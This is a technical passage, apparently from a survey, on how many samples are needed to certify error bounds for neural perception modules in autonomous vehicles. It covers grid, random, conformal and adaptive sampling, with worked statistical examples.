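The stabilising controller makes the effects of the unknown start and of each sensor error fade with time. Suppose each effect shrinks by a fifth at every step, and neither the starting uncertainty nor the sensor error exceeds 0.1 metres. The effects then add up to at most 0.1 / 0.2, so the vehicle ends within 0.5 metres of its target. The resets keep the samples independent. Where a reset is impractical, the vehicle can approximate one by waiting with no reference input until it settles.

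Because the vehicle can miss its targets, the samples thin out near the edges of the box. Dean and Recht therefore make the box √2 times as wide as the region in which they want the guarantee. This margin also takes up a larger share of the targets as the dimension grows, from half in two dimensions to seven-eighths in six.

The scheme assumes that each camera pose gives a unique image and that nearby poses give similar ones. Dean and Recht consider this reasonable in surroundings with enough visible features. A long straight road with identical markings would violate the assumption, unless p omits position along the road.

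### Removing and shortening axes

The simplest way to save samples is to leave out state variables that do not affect the image. A single sharp photograph looks the same whether the car is moving or parked, so Chou and colleagues did not sample speed. This reduced the number of variables they sampled from four to three for their car and from six to three for their quadrotor. With ten cells per axis, the quadrotor's grid would shrink from a million samples to a thousand.

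The assumption fails if fast motion blurs the image. It can also fail if the module uses earlier images, since its error then depends on how the vehicle reached its current state. A module's error can also depend on variables it does not estimate. The module on Li and colleagues' racing drone estimates four variables, the three position coordinates and the yaw angle. Other sensors measure roll and pitch, but both still tilt the camera, so a sampling plan that left them out could miss large errors.

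Position estimates can fail when the training data cover position but not heading, as happened with a simulated car in Dean and Recht's experiments. They collected 2,000 training points while the car drove anticlockwise around circles with radii of about 19 to 25 metres. The positions filled a ring, but the car faced only one way at each of them. When it then followed a slightly different path within the ring, it met headings it had not seen in training. Its position estimates became inaccurate, and it drifted out of the ring and lost control. A test on a grid of 2,500 positions could not have exposed the gap, because the headings in the test also followed anticlockwise driving.

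Symmetry can also remove an axis. Hsieh and colleagues used it to leave out position along a straight road. A mirror symmetry between the left and right halves of a lane would save much less, because it only halves the number of samples. It would also require both the scene and the network to be symmetric. Low sun from one side breaks the scene's symmetry, and LaneNet's bias differed between parts of the lane even without such an obvious cause.

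Another option is to learn a separate envelope for each output. This saves samples only if each output's error depends on a subset of the state variables. For example, if a module has two outputs and the error of each depends on three of six variables, two grids of 1,000 samples can replace one grid of a million. If both errors depend on all six variables, separate envelopes may be tighter but won't reduce the number of samples.

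Designers often cannot show that a variable has no effect on the error, but they may be able to show that its effect is small. They can then space the samples widely along that axis. Let Lᵢ be the most the error can change per unit along axis i, and kᵢ the number of cells on that axis. The buffer for unseen errors is then at most

L₁ / 2k₁ + L₂ / 2k₂ + … + L_d / 2k_d.

For a fixed buffer, the number of samples is smallest when every axis contributes equally to the buffer. Suppose a six-dimensional region has two axes with a constant of 0.5 metres per unit and four with a constant of 0.05. Dividing each of the first two axes into ten cells and leaving the other four undivided gives a buffer of 0.15 metres with 100 samples. If all six constants were 0.5, the same buffer would take a million samples.

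These 100 samples never vary the last four coordinates, so they provide no evidence that the small constants are right. Checking the constants requires extra measurements that vary each of those coordinates at many different states, because a variable that hardly matters in mid-lane may matter a great deal at the edge of the lane.

An axis can also be short because the system moves very little along it. Six of the seven joints on Chou and colleagues' arm varied by less than 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees), while the seventh joint and the three object angles each varied by 120 degrees. If cells were 0.18 radians wide, each short axis would need one division and each long axis 12, so one sample per cell would require 20,736 samples. The 62,500 images are therefore less sparse than three points per axis suggests.

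### Sampling along a reference path

If the vehicle follows a planned path, engineers can sample only a tube around it. Suppose a path in 12 dimensions is ten cells long, and the tube is two cells wide in each of the other 11 directions. The tube contains 10 × 2^11, or 20,480 cells, compared with 10^12 in the full grid. The count still grows exponentially with dimension, but the base is now the tube's width in cells. If the tube is three cells wide, the count rises to about 1.8 million.

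Li and colleagues sampled along the reference path for their racing drone, partly because its perception uses a particle filter. The filter keeps many estimates of the drone's position, moves them according to the expected motion, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest image. Its accuracy can improve over time and can drop in sharp turns. Sampling along the path gives the filter a history similar to that of a real flight, which placing the drone at an arbitrary state would not.

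They called for at least 5,756 training samples, equivalent to about two per axis in 12 dimensions. That number comes from a statistical formula that does not depend on dimension, and it supports a claim about a percentage of draws, not about every state. They aimed for an envelope containing at least 70% of estimates, and set the target this low because the perception was so sensitive.

The envelope contained 72.4% of the training samples and 93.6% of the estimates in 20 further simulated flights. All 20 flights stayed inside the computed reachable set. But every flight began in a box only 0.02 units wide along each position axis, so the result is little evidence of how a drone would behave after a gust pushed it off course.

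Leeman and colleagues also checked one of their error bounds, a constant, along a trajectory, using a perception map trained on 1,096 images taken under varying light. The bound held for 99.8% of the measurements, but this result does not show how well it would hold a short distance from the trajectory.

Sampling a tube works only if the vehicle stays inside it, and the proof that it will stay inside depends on the error bound learned there. Chou and colleagues therefore rejected any plan whose tube left the region where their bounds were valid. When they removed that check, the car left its computed tube in 90 of 150 runs.

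Dean and Recht saw a similar failure with a simulated drone with a downward-facing camera. It had trained on circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres and could follow an ellipse inside that ring. On a narrower ellipse that passed within 32 metres of the centre, its errors grew until it left the sampled area and became unstable. It briefly regained accurate estimates but did not recover.

### Low-discrepancy sequences

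Random draws form clumps and leave gaps. *Low-discrepancy sequences* are fixed lists of points designed to fill a region more evenly. A common example is the Halton sequence, which finds each coordinate by writing the point's position in the list in a prime base and placing the reversed digits after "0." The first axis uses base 2, the second uses base 3, and each further axis uses the next prime. For the 6th point, 6 is 110 in base 2, so the first coordinate is 0.011 in base 2, or 3/8. In base 3, 6 is 20, so the second coordinate is 0.02 in base 3, or 2/9.

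*Discrepancy* is the largest mismatch, over all boxes in the region, between the share of points in a box and the box's share of the volume. A low value limits the covering radius, because a large empty box would be a large mismatch. *Improving Efficiency of Sampling-based Motion Planning via Message-Passing Monte Carlo* (2024) gives the relation as

covering radius ≤ discrepancy^(1/d).

A discrepancy of 0.001 guarantees a covering radius of at most about 0.03 in two dimensions, but 0.42 in eight. Points can therefore be spread very evenly by volume and still leave large gaps.

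*Deterministic Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2015) compares such sequences with random sampling. The covering radius of a good sequence shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/d), which is better than random sampling by a factor of log(n)^(1/d). For a million points, and ignoring constants, that factor is about 3.7 in two dimensions and 1.4 in eight. Random sampling needs roughly log(n) times as many points to reach the same radius, or about 14 times as many in this example. That saving is useful when every image takes time, but the radius still shrinks only as n^(-1/d).

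*Dispertio* (2019) adapts the idea to robots that cannot move freely in every direction by using a function that finds the best path between two states. This suits motion planning, where a gap matters if the robot cannot easily cross it. For an error envelope, distance should measure how much the perception error can change between two states.

In the maximum norm, no sequence can have a smaller covering radius than a complete grid with the same number of points, one at the centre of each cell. But a grid wastes samples when some variables do not affect the error. A million-point grid in six dimensions has only ten values per axis. If the error depends on two of the variables, the grid contains only 100 combinations of them, each repeated 10,000 times, with a covering radius of 0.05. The first million points of a Halton sequence contain a million different combinations of those two variables,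 with a covering radius below 0.01. Random draws also avoid the repetition, so Halton points and random draws are both safer than a grid when designers do not know which variables affect the error.

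## Random sampling and what its percentages guarantee

A grid needs more samples with each added dimension because it supports a claim about every state. Li and colleagues claimed only that a given fraction of random draws would fall inside the envelope, and the number of samples needed to check that does not depend on the dimension.

### Why the dimension drops out

Suppose the envelope is finished and the designers have chosen a *sampling distribution*, the probability law that generates random states and conditions. They draw one state and one set of conditions, render the image, run the perception module and check whether the estimate lies inside the envelope. The estimate lies inside with a fixed probability p. Repeated draws are therefore like tosses of a biased coin, and a thousand of them estimate p equally well whether each draw involves two variables or twelve.

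The number of dimensions still affects how wide a region of failures the claim allows. A square with 1% of the area spans a tenth of each axis in two dimensions, while a cube with 1% of the volume spans 68% of each axis in twelve. An envelope that holds for 99% of uniform draws in twelve dimensions could therefore fail everywhere in a block that spans about two-thirds of each variable's range.

### How LearnContract works

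Li and colleagues call their procedure LearnContract. The designers choose a region of states, a range of conditions, a sampling distribution and a target share of estimates that the envelope should contain. They also choose ε, the gap they can tolerate between the measured share and the true one, and δ, the probability that the gap turns out larger. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Calculate the number of samples, n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).
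2. Draw n pairs of states and conditions, and run the perception module on each.
3. Fit the estimates as a function of the state by regression. This function is the centre of the envelope.
4. Measure how far each estimate lies from the centre.
5. Fit a second function to those distances by *quantile regression*, so that the target share plus ε of them fall below it. This function is the radius.

Quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile, rather than the average that ordinary regression estimates, by penalizing errors differently in the two directions. For a 91% target, the penalty is 0.91 for each unit by which the radius falls short of a sample and 0.09 for each unit by which it overshoots. Raising a constant radius slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.91 per unit for every sample above it and adds 0.09 per unit for every sample below it. These changes balance when 9% of the samples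 lie above the radius.

The formula in step 1 comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its true value. If p̂ is the share of samples inside the envelope, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Setting the square root equal to ε and solving for n gives the sample size.

For the aircraft, Li and colleagues wanted 90% of estimates inside the envelope, with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%. That gives 6.908 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 samples, which they rounded up to 40,000. The drone's 5,756 samples come from ε = 2% and δ = 1%, which give 4.605 / 0.0008. Increasing precision takes many more samples than increasing confidence, since halving ε quadruples the number of samples, while making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 to the aircraft's total.

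### Fitting and checking with the same samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an envelope chosen before the draws. LearnContract fits its envelope to the draws and then measures the share on the same draws, so the inequality does not apply as stated.

An envelope can contain every sample it was fitted to and still fail on new ones. Suppose it places a tiny ball around the measured estimate at every sampled state, and around some absurd value everywhere else. It contains all 34,539 samples, so the formula would put the true share at 99% or more, but the share on new draws would be close to zero. A regression with a few dozen coefficients is unlikely to overfit 40,000 samples this badly, so the aircraft's 92.4% is probably not far off, though the published proof doesn't establish that.

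One remedy, when the designers pick the best of K candidate envelopes, is to replace δ with δ/K, which makes the inequality hold for all K at once. For a million candidates, this would triple the aircraft's sample size to about 103,600. Fitting a function means choosing from infinitely many candidates, so statisticians replace the ln K term with some other measure of how flexible the function is.

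For neural networks, this *complexity term* can be enormous. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network that takes a quadcopter's estimate of a landing pad's position and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Their theorem bounds the failure rate by the training loss, plus a small ε, plus

(12/α) · L_g · √( parameters / samples ),

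where α is a training setting and L_g is the most that the network's score can change per unit of change in its parameters. The network has about 10,900 parameters, and they trained it on 5,000 samples, so the term is 17.7 times L_g/α. A failure rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if L_g/α is below 0.056. If that ratio were 1, bringing the term down to 1% would take about 16 billion samples.

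Their better evidence is a separate test flight, in which only 0.19% of the ellipsoids missed the true position. They describe the test as about 300 measurements, but one miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so the 0.19% must come from a longer test or an average of several.

Li and colleagues also reuse data when they narrow the conditions and refit the envelope after a failed proof, which took 12 rounds for the aircraft and 23 for the drone. Each fit has a chance δ of being misleading, and the loop stops at the first envelope for which the proof succeeds. For the drone, 24 fits at 1% each guarantee only 76% confidence, not 99%. Dividing δ by 24 would restore the 99% but raise the sample size per fit from 5,756 to about 9,730.

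The narrowing step removes both the conditions that produced large errors and the samples drawn under them. In one check, Li and colleagues began with 80,000 samples and had 62,638 left after six refinements, while the share inside the envelope rose from 85.9% to 89.1%. They take this as evidence that refinement preserves conformance. Part of the rise may be real, since the worst conditions are gone, but refinement also selected the surviving samples for their small errors. Drawing new samples from the remaining conditions would show how much each effect contributed.

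### Testing on fresh draws

Setting some samples aside for testing avoids all of these problems, because the envelope is then fixed before the test begins. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the tightest formula for such a test. If k of n fresh estimates fall outside the envelope, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true failure rate is at most the ε that solves

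Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(n−j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures when the true rate is ε.

Suppose Li and colleagues had tested the aircraft's envelope on 2,000 fresh draws and again found 92.4% inside. With δ = 0.1%, this formula would put the true share above 90%, so they could have confirmed their target with a test set one-twentieth the size of the training set. Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower bound of only 88.2% from the same result, because its margin has to hold even when the true share is near one half, where random counts vary most.

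The difference is greatest when no estimate falls outside the envelope. The formula then reduces to (1 − ε)^n = δ, the *zero-violation bound*. To show with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of estimates fall outside, the designers need 688 draws without a failure, compared with 34,539 under Hoeffding's inequality.

Confirming a share of 90% at the same confidence takes only 66 draws, but the envelope must hold for all of them. An envelope whose true share is exactly 91% has a 0.2% chance of passing, while one whose true share is 99.9% has a 94% chance. The second envelope would also be wider, which makes the safety proof harder.

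### Scenarios and conformal prediction

Holding samples back for a test leaves fewer for the fit. The *scenario approach*, which Marco Campi and Simone Garatti did much to develop, uses every sample for both. The designers look for the smallest envelope that contains all N samples. If this is a convex optimisation problem with d adjustable coefficients, at most d of the samples hold the solution in place, and removing any of the others would not change it. Those others therefore work rather like a test that the envelope has already passed. The required N satisfies

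Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

An envelope for one estimated quantity, such as lateral offset, has 14 coefficients if its centre and radius are both linear functions of six state variables. Supporting the 1% claim at 99.9% confidence then takes about 2,840 samples. With twelve state variables, the envelope has 26 coefficients and needs about 4,450 samples. The number of samples depends on the dimension again, but only through the number of coefficients.

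The drawback is that the envelope must include the worst sample, so a single glare-blinded image could make it too wide for the proof. *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024) uses another version of the theory, which sets ε after the fit, based on how many samples were needed to determine the solution. Paccagnan and colleagues extend this idea to any fitting method, including neural networks. Their algorithm fits a small subset of the data, finds the remaining sample that violates the requirement most, adds it to the subset and refits. It stops when no sample outside the subset violates the requirement, and a smaller final subset gives a stronger guarantee. Their experiments cover control design and reachability, but the same method would work for an error envelope.

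*Conformal prediction* uses N new samples to set the size of an envelope the designers have already fitted. They give each sample a score, such as its distance from the centre divided by the radius, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The bound is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A further draw is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the order, so its score is at or below the bound with probability at least 1 − α. If the bound is 1.2, the designers increase the radius by 20%.

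For a 99% claim, 99 draws are enough, but the 99% is an average over all possible sets of 99 draws. Any one set has a 37% chance of giving a bound that covers less than 99% of future draws. Paccagnan and colleagues also give a version with a stated confidence, based on the same binomial formula. At 99.9% confidence, the designers need 688 draws and must use the largest score as the bound.

The table compares the methods for the claim that at most 1% of estimates fall outside the envelope.

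| Method | Samples | Confidence | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 34,539 | 99.9% | Envelope fixed beforehand, no sample outside |
| Zero-violation bound | 688 | 99.9% | Envelope fixed beforehand, no sample outside |
| Scenario approach | 2,840 | 99.9% | Convex fit with 14 coefficients, every sample inside |
| Conformal prediction | 99 | On average only | Fresh samples, envelope widened to the largest score |
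| Conformal prediction | 688 | 99.9% | Fresh samples, envelope widened to the largest score |

Every row with a stated confidence contains two probabilities: a 0.1% chance that the samples were misleading and, even if they were not, up to 1% of future estimates that may fall outside the envelope. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, considers the second probability undesirable in some safety-critical applications and points to Lipschitz bounds as the alternative, although these bring back the dependence on dimension.

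### What the draws represent

These guarantees hold for whichever sampling distribution the designers choose, but only for that distribution. The percentage of estimates inside the envelope can be quite different under another one. In 30 simulated landings that Li and colleagues ran under the same range of lighting, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates (98.6%) fell inside the envelope, compared with 92.4% of the training draws. For the drone, the percentage rose from 72.4% to 93.6%.

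The aircraft's result is easy to explain because its training draws came from across a large region, while the landings stayed close to the approach path. The drone's result is more surprising because its training draws followed its reference path. The draws may have been more scattered than the flights, or the particle filter may have had more time to settle in flight.

The size of the change gives a minimum for how much the two sets of draws differed. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. One such event is that the estimate lies inside the envelope, so a fixed envelope's share can change by at most this distance. The drone's share changed by about 21 percentage points, so the distance between its flights and its training draws was roughly 0.21 or more, although 20 flights give only a rough measurement.

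The share can also fall when conditions differ from those in training. Sun and colleagues trained their network with a camera buffer of one image, then tested it with larger buffers, which made the images lag further behind the quadcopter's true position. With a buffer of five, the failure rate rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. Collecting more training data with a buffer of one could not have revealed this.

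Designers can choose among three kinds of sampling distribution. *Uniform* sampling covers the whole region evenly, including states that the vehicle would reach only after a gust or a fault. With many variables, though, most uniform draws are extreme for at least one variable. The share of draws that fall in the outer tenth at either end of at least one axis is 36% with two variables and 93% with twelve. The resulting percentage therefore mostly describes the edges of the region. If the vehicle's usual path fills less than 1% of the volume, an envelope could hold for 99% of uniform draws and fail everywhere along the path.

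*Path-based* sampling concentrates on the states the vehicle normally visits. It represents routine operation better, but provides little evidence about states where the vehicle has been pushed off course, where an accurate estimate may matter most.

*Expected-use* sampling draws states and conditions as often as they will occur in service, so the percentage can be read as a failure rate in service. The designers have to know those frequencies, and rare conditions get very few samples. A condition that occurs in one drive in 1,000 would get about 40 of 40,000 draws, so an envelope that failed every time in that condition could still score 99.9%.

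A practical compromise is to sample each condition separately and combine the results afterwards. Suppose LaneNet's envelope holds for 99% of daytime draws and 80% of draws at dawn. Weighting the two conditions equally gives 89.5% overall, while assuming that only one drive in twenty takes place at dawn gives 98%. Both figures come from the same samples, and the 80% for dawn is more useful to the designers than either.

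### Frames and flights

Over 30 simulated landings of about 1,000 steps each, 98.6% of the estimates fell inside the envelope. The other 410 fell outside it, about 14 per landing, but the safety proof assumes that none do.

Neither the total nor the per-frame percentage shows how many flights were free of violations. If each estimate had failed independently, any given flight would have had about a one in a million chance of being clean. At the other extreme, all 410 failures could have come from a single flight, leaving 29 of the 30 clean.

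A flight can violate the envelope without crashing, and all 30 landings were safe. A brief error may do no harm, because the controller can correct it a moment later. But the proof does not cover a flight after its first violation, so the simulations are the only evidence that such a flight is safe.

Designers could try to convert a per-frame claim into a per-flight claim. The chance of at least one violation in a flight is at most the sum of the chances at each step. So if the average failure rate per step is at most 0.005%, at least 95% of 1,000-step flights will have no violations. Showing that the rate is this low with 99.9% confidence would take about 138,000 independent frames without a failure. Those frames would also have to follow the distribution of states in real flights, which the designers can only learn by flying.

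Sampling whole flights is more direct. To make the same claim, the designers need 135 flights without a violation. That is about 135,000 frames, so the amount of rendering is almost the same, but they don't have to assume anything about how errors are spread within a flight.

Frames from one flight don't count as separate flights, because every formula in this section assumes that draws are independent or at least *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Consecutive frames are nearly identical images, so if one estimate is wrong, the next probably is too. Frames from one real drive also share that day's conditions. The 30 landings therefore count as 30 independent draws, not 30,000. With one flight in 30 outside the reachable set, the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 15% on the true rate at 95% confidence. With no unsafe landing in 30,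 up to 9.5% of landings could still be unsafe at the same confidence.

### Conformal bounds on whole runs

Two studies apply conformal prediction to perception errors, treating each whole run as one sample. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, and Geng and colleagues extended it later that year. Both studies score a run in each region of the state space it enters by its largest perception error there, and set each region's bound from those scores.

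The regions split the permitted failure rate equally. With seven regions and a 95% target for the whole run, each region may fail in 5%/7, or about 0.7%, of runs. If 1,500 runs pass through a region, its bound is the tenth-largest score. If each of 90 time steps had its own bound instead, each step could fail in only 0.056% of runs, and conformal prediction would need at least 1,799 runs to give any finite bound.

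Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They collected 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. Depending on the number of regions, the errors stayed within the bounds for the whole run in 94.7% to 96.1% of the test runs. The figures slightly below 95% are within the variation expected from samples of this size.

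With seven regions, the bounds also produced smaller reachable sets, whose widths added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method that varied the bound with time instead of state. For the other system, a small racing car that steers by laser scanner, the bounds held throughout 96.6% to 97.7% of the test runs. This was more than the target, probably because adding up the regions' failure rates overstates the total when the same run fails in several regions.

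In the Mountain Car experiment, which Geng and colleagues present as a test under distribution shift, the images had a blur that was new to the perception network. The runs that set the bounds had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment shows that the method can calibrate a network working outside its training conditions but does not test what happens when conditions change after calibration.

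### When the controller or the conditions change

A guarantee for whole runs also depends on the controller, because the controller determines which states a run visits. Both studies collect their runs with the same controller that they verify, and Waite and colleagues leave data from a different controller to future work. If engineers retune the steering after calibration, the old and new runs are no longer exchangeable. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating separate error probabilities for each state, which do not depend on how often a controller visits it. This works when the states are discrete, but in a continuous space each cell contains many states, and a new controller may visit the ones with the worst errors more often.

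If the designers can limit how far the distribution will shift, they can allow for it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for conformal bounds. With N calibration runs and a total variation distance of d between the old and new distributions, the permitted failure rate rises from α to

α + (N / (N + 1)) · (2d − d²).

For α = 5%, d = 0.1 and 1,500 runs, the guaranteed failure rate rises to 24%. *Robust* conformal prediction instead widens the bound in advance to keep the original guarantee. According to *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), this requires a limit on the shift that is smaller than the permitted failure rate, and a larger limit requires a larger calibration set. *Adaptive* conformal prediction can handle any shift by adjusting the bound during operation,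 but its guarantee is slightly weaker. This suits a safety monitor, but a proof completed before deployment needs a fixed bound.

Some controllers cause a shift by using the envelope to choose which measurements to act on. Sun and colleagues' quadcopter lands only when its ellipsoid is small enough to fit inside the target area, and otherwise moves and measures again. The 0.19% failure rate is an average over all ellipsoids. If one measurement in ten gave a small ellipsoid and all the failures were among those, the failure rate for the measurements that the quadcopter acted on would be 1.9%. Its ten test landings all succeeded, while a version that acted on every measurement failed in nine out of ten. That is strong evidence that the ellipsoids helped, but ten successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

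## Adaptive sampling: choosing the next point to label

Grids and random draws both fix the sampling plan before any errors are measured. Many of the images then come from states where the module is accurate and the controller could tolerate a large error. Adaptive sampling uses the errors measured so far to choose the next state. It puts more samples where the error is large or uncertain, or where the safety proof allows only a small error. Li and colleagues adapt only the range of conditions, narrowing it after a failed proof, and still sample within it from a distribution chosen in advance.

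### Splitting cells by error budget

The *error budget* at a state is the largest error the safety proof allows there. In the lane-keeping example, it could be computed with the optimisation program that Hsieh and colleagues used to find the largest safe error for each cell.

Take a cell with half-width r, and let b be the smallest budget anywhere in it. If the error at the centre is a, the error anywhere in the cell is at most a + L·r. A subdivision algorithm applies this bound to each cell:

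1. If L·r is greater than b, split the cell without measuring, because no measurement could bring the bound within the budget.
2. Otherwise, measure the error a at the centre.
3. If a is greater than the budget at the centre itself, record a violation and stop, because smaller cells cannot help at that state.
4. If a + L·r is at most b, close the cell.
5. Otherwise, split the cell and treat each part in the same way.

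If every cell closes, the error is within the budget at every state, and a + L·r can serve as the envelope's radius in each cell.

In a one-dimensional example, the car's distance from the lane centre is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and L is 2 metres per unit on this scale. Every measurement shows an error of 0.02 metres. The budget is 0.22 metres over the inner 80% of the range and 0.07 metres over the outer 20%, near the lane edge. In the inner part, r can be at most (0.22 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.1, so four cells of width 0.2 are enough. In the outer part, r can be at most 0.025, which takes four cells of width 0.05. The total is 8 cells, compared with 20 for a uniform grid, which would need the narrow cells everywhere.

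The number of images saved depends on how the starting cells line up with the point where the budget changes. With five starting cells of width 0.2, the algorithm closes the inner four immediately and halves the outer one twice without measuring, so it needs 8 images. If it instead starts with one cell covering the whole range and keeps halving, one cell straddles the point where the budget changes and has to meet the stricter limit. It then finishes with 14 cells after 18 images, which is hardly better than the grid.

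The *margin*, b − a, determines how small the cells must be. Halving it multiplies the number of cells by 2^d in d dimensions. Where the error exactly equals the budget, the margin is zero and the splitting never ends. Engineers therefore need to set a minimum cell size and must treat any cell still open at that size as unproved.

With adaptive splitting, the number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension. If heading is a second axis and the budget still depends only on lateral position, the example takes 100 cells instead of 400. With six axes, it takes about 12.8 million instead of 64 million. The saving cannot exceed a factor of five, because the strict budget applies to a fifth of the volume and that fifth needs the finest cells.

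*Certified Learning-Enabled Noise-Aware Motion Planning for Urban Air Mobility* (Park, Elfar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar algorithm to model how loud an electric air taxi sounds from the ground. Each aerodynamic simulation took one to four days, which made careful sampling worthwhile. Instead of a Lipschitz constant, the algorithm relies on monotonicity, since the aircraft gets louder as it flies faster and quieter as it moves away. Two opposite corners of a cell therefore bound the noise everywhere inside it. If the noise at those corners differed by more than 1.5 decibels, the algorithm halved the cell along each axis.

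They divided the directions around the aircraft into 22 sectors and bounded a neural network's prediction error in each. The bounds ranged from 8.8 to 20.2 decibels with uniform sampling and from 5.2 to 8.3 with adaptive sampling. They compared the bounds but not the numbers of samples, so the result shows greater precision but doesn't measure how many samples adaptive sampling saves. Monotonicity held for more than 99.98% of their data, and they attributed the exceptions to numerical errors in the simulation. Perception error rarely has such a simple pattern. For example, a runway detector may do badly both far from the runway, where it looks tiny, and very close, where its corners leave the frame.

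### The link to Lipschitz optimisation

The splitting rule is closely related to the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, which finds the maximum of a function with a known Lipschitz constant. At each step, the algorithm calculates from all the samples the highest value the function could have at each point, then measures where this upper bound is highest. In the earlier grid example with two samples 0.1 apart, it would next measure the point between them where the error could reach 0.20 metres. With a constant budget, the search can stop when the highest upper bound falls to the budget or when a measured error exceeds the budget.

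The number of measurements needed to come within ε of a function's maximum depends heavily on the function's shape. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) shows that this number grows no faster than log(1/ε) in the easiest case, such as a single sharp peak, but can grow as a power of 1/ε if large parts of the region have values close to the maximum.

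*Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) cites an earlier proof that no other algorithm has a better worst case. But the worst case can require many labels. In the one-dimensional example, splitting would also end with 20 cells if the 0.07-metre budget applied across the whole range.

### Sampling near the limit with a Gaussian process

A *Gaussian process* replaces the Lipschitz constant with the assumption that the unknown error function is a random draw from a family of functions in which nearby states tend to have similar errors. A formula called the *kernel* sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance. After fitting the process to the measured errors, engineers can calculate a mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) for the error at any other state x. The standard deviation is small near the samples and grows with distance from them.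 The process can also allow for image noise, which would make a Lipschitz constant infinite.

To check an error against a budget, we don't need an accurate estimate everywhere. If the budget is 0.22 metres and the error is certainly below 0.1, its exact value does not matter. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, built an algorithm on this idea. It takes a finite list of candidate points and a threshold h, and repeats three steps:

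1. For each unclassified point, calculate the interval from μ − cσ to μ + cσ, and keep only the part that overlaps the point's earlier intervals.
2. If the whole interval lies on one side of h, give or take a tolerance ε, classify the point as above or below the threshold.
3. Measure the unclassified point with the greatest *ambiguity*, which is the distance from h to the nearer end of its interval.

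If we ignore the earlier intervals, the ambiguity is

c · σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|.

With c = 1.96, this is the *straddle* rule, which Brent Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005 without a theoretical justification. Suppose the threshold h is 0.20 metres. A state with a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 0.029, while one with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08 scores 0.057. The rule picks the second state, which is farther from the threshold but much more uncertain. If the budget varies with the state, engineers can model the error minus the budget and set h to zero.

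Gotovos and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm classifies every candidate correctly to within ε of the threshold. The proof assumes that the function is a draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel. It also requires a large c, about 6.6 at the hundredth measurement with 10,000 candidates and δ = 5%. They considered these values conservative and used c = 3 in their experiments, so the theorem does not cover those experiments.

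One experiment mapped where the chlorophyll in Lake Zurich exceeded a limit, and the other found which of 1,568 internet servers took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. In both experiments, the paper's algorithm and the straddle rule performed about equally well. Both methods clearly did better than measuring wherever σ was greatest, which uses samples on places far from the threshold.

The algorithm also chooses points in batches of 30, which suits a real vehicle that has to travel between samples. The 30 highest-scoring points tend to lie close together and give nearly the same information, so the algorithm updates σ after each choice. It can do this before taking any measurements because σ depends only on where the samples are. On the lake, choosing one point at a time required more than six times as much travel to reach the same accuracy.

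Later methods relax some of these conditions. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) allows some points to cost more or give noisier readings than others, as a drive at dawn might. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the point expected to add most to the region classified as above the threshold, and guarantee long-run exploration even if the kernel is wrong. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) concerns when to stop sampling.

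The original guarantee covers only the candidate points. *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (2026) extends it to the whole space by adding a margin of L times the grid's covering radius, so the guarantee again requires a Lipschitz constant, L. Its algorithm samples only inside the region already certified as safe, as many real vehicles would have to.

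Gaussian-process methods for finding a threshold also assume that the function is continuous, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out. The paper studies simulators whose output jumps, as a lane detector's does when it switches to the neighbouring lane's markings.

### Bayesian Safety Validation on a runway detector

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied a Gaussian process to a neural network that finds runways in camera images (*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, 2023). The network was a prototype for landing an autonomous cargo aircraft, and the team included engineers from Xwing, the company developing it. They used a flight simulator to vary the glide slope angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They counted an image as a failure if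 the network missed the runway.

Since each test gives only a yes or a no, they fitted the process to a transformed scale and converted its output into a predicted failure probability, f(x). They also specified an *operational model*, p(x), which describes how likely each approach is in service. It centres on a glide slope of 3 degrees. In each round, the method adds one point by each of three rules:

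- Exploration picks the point where σ(x), weighted by p(x), is greatest.
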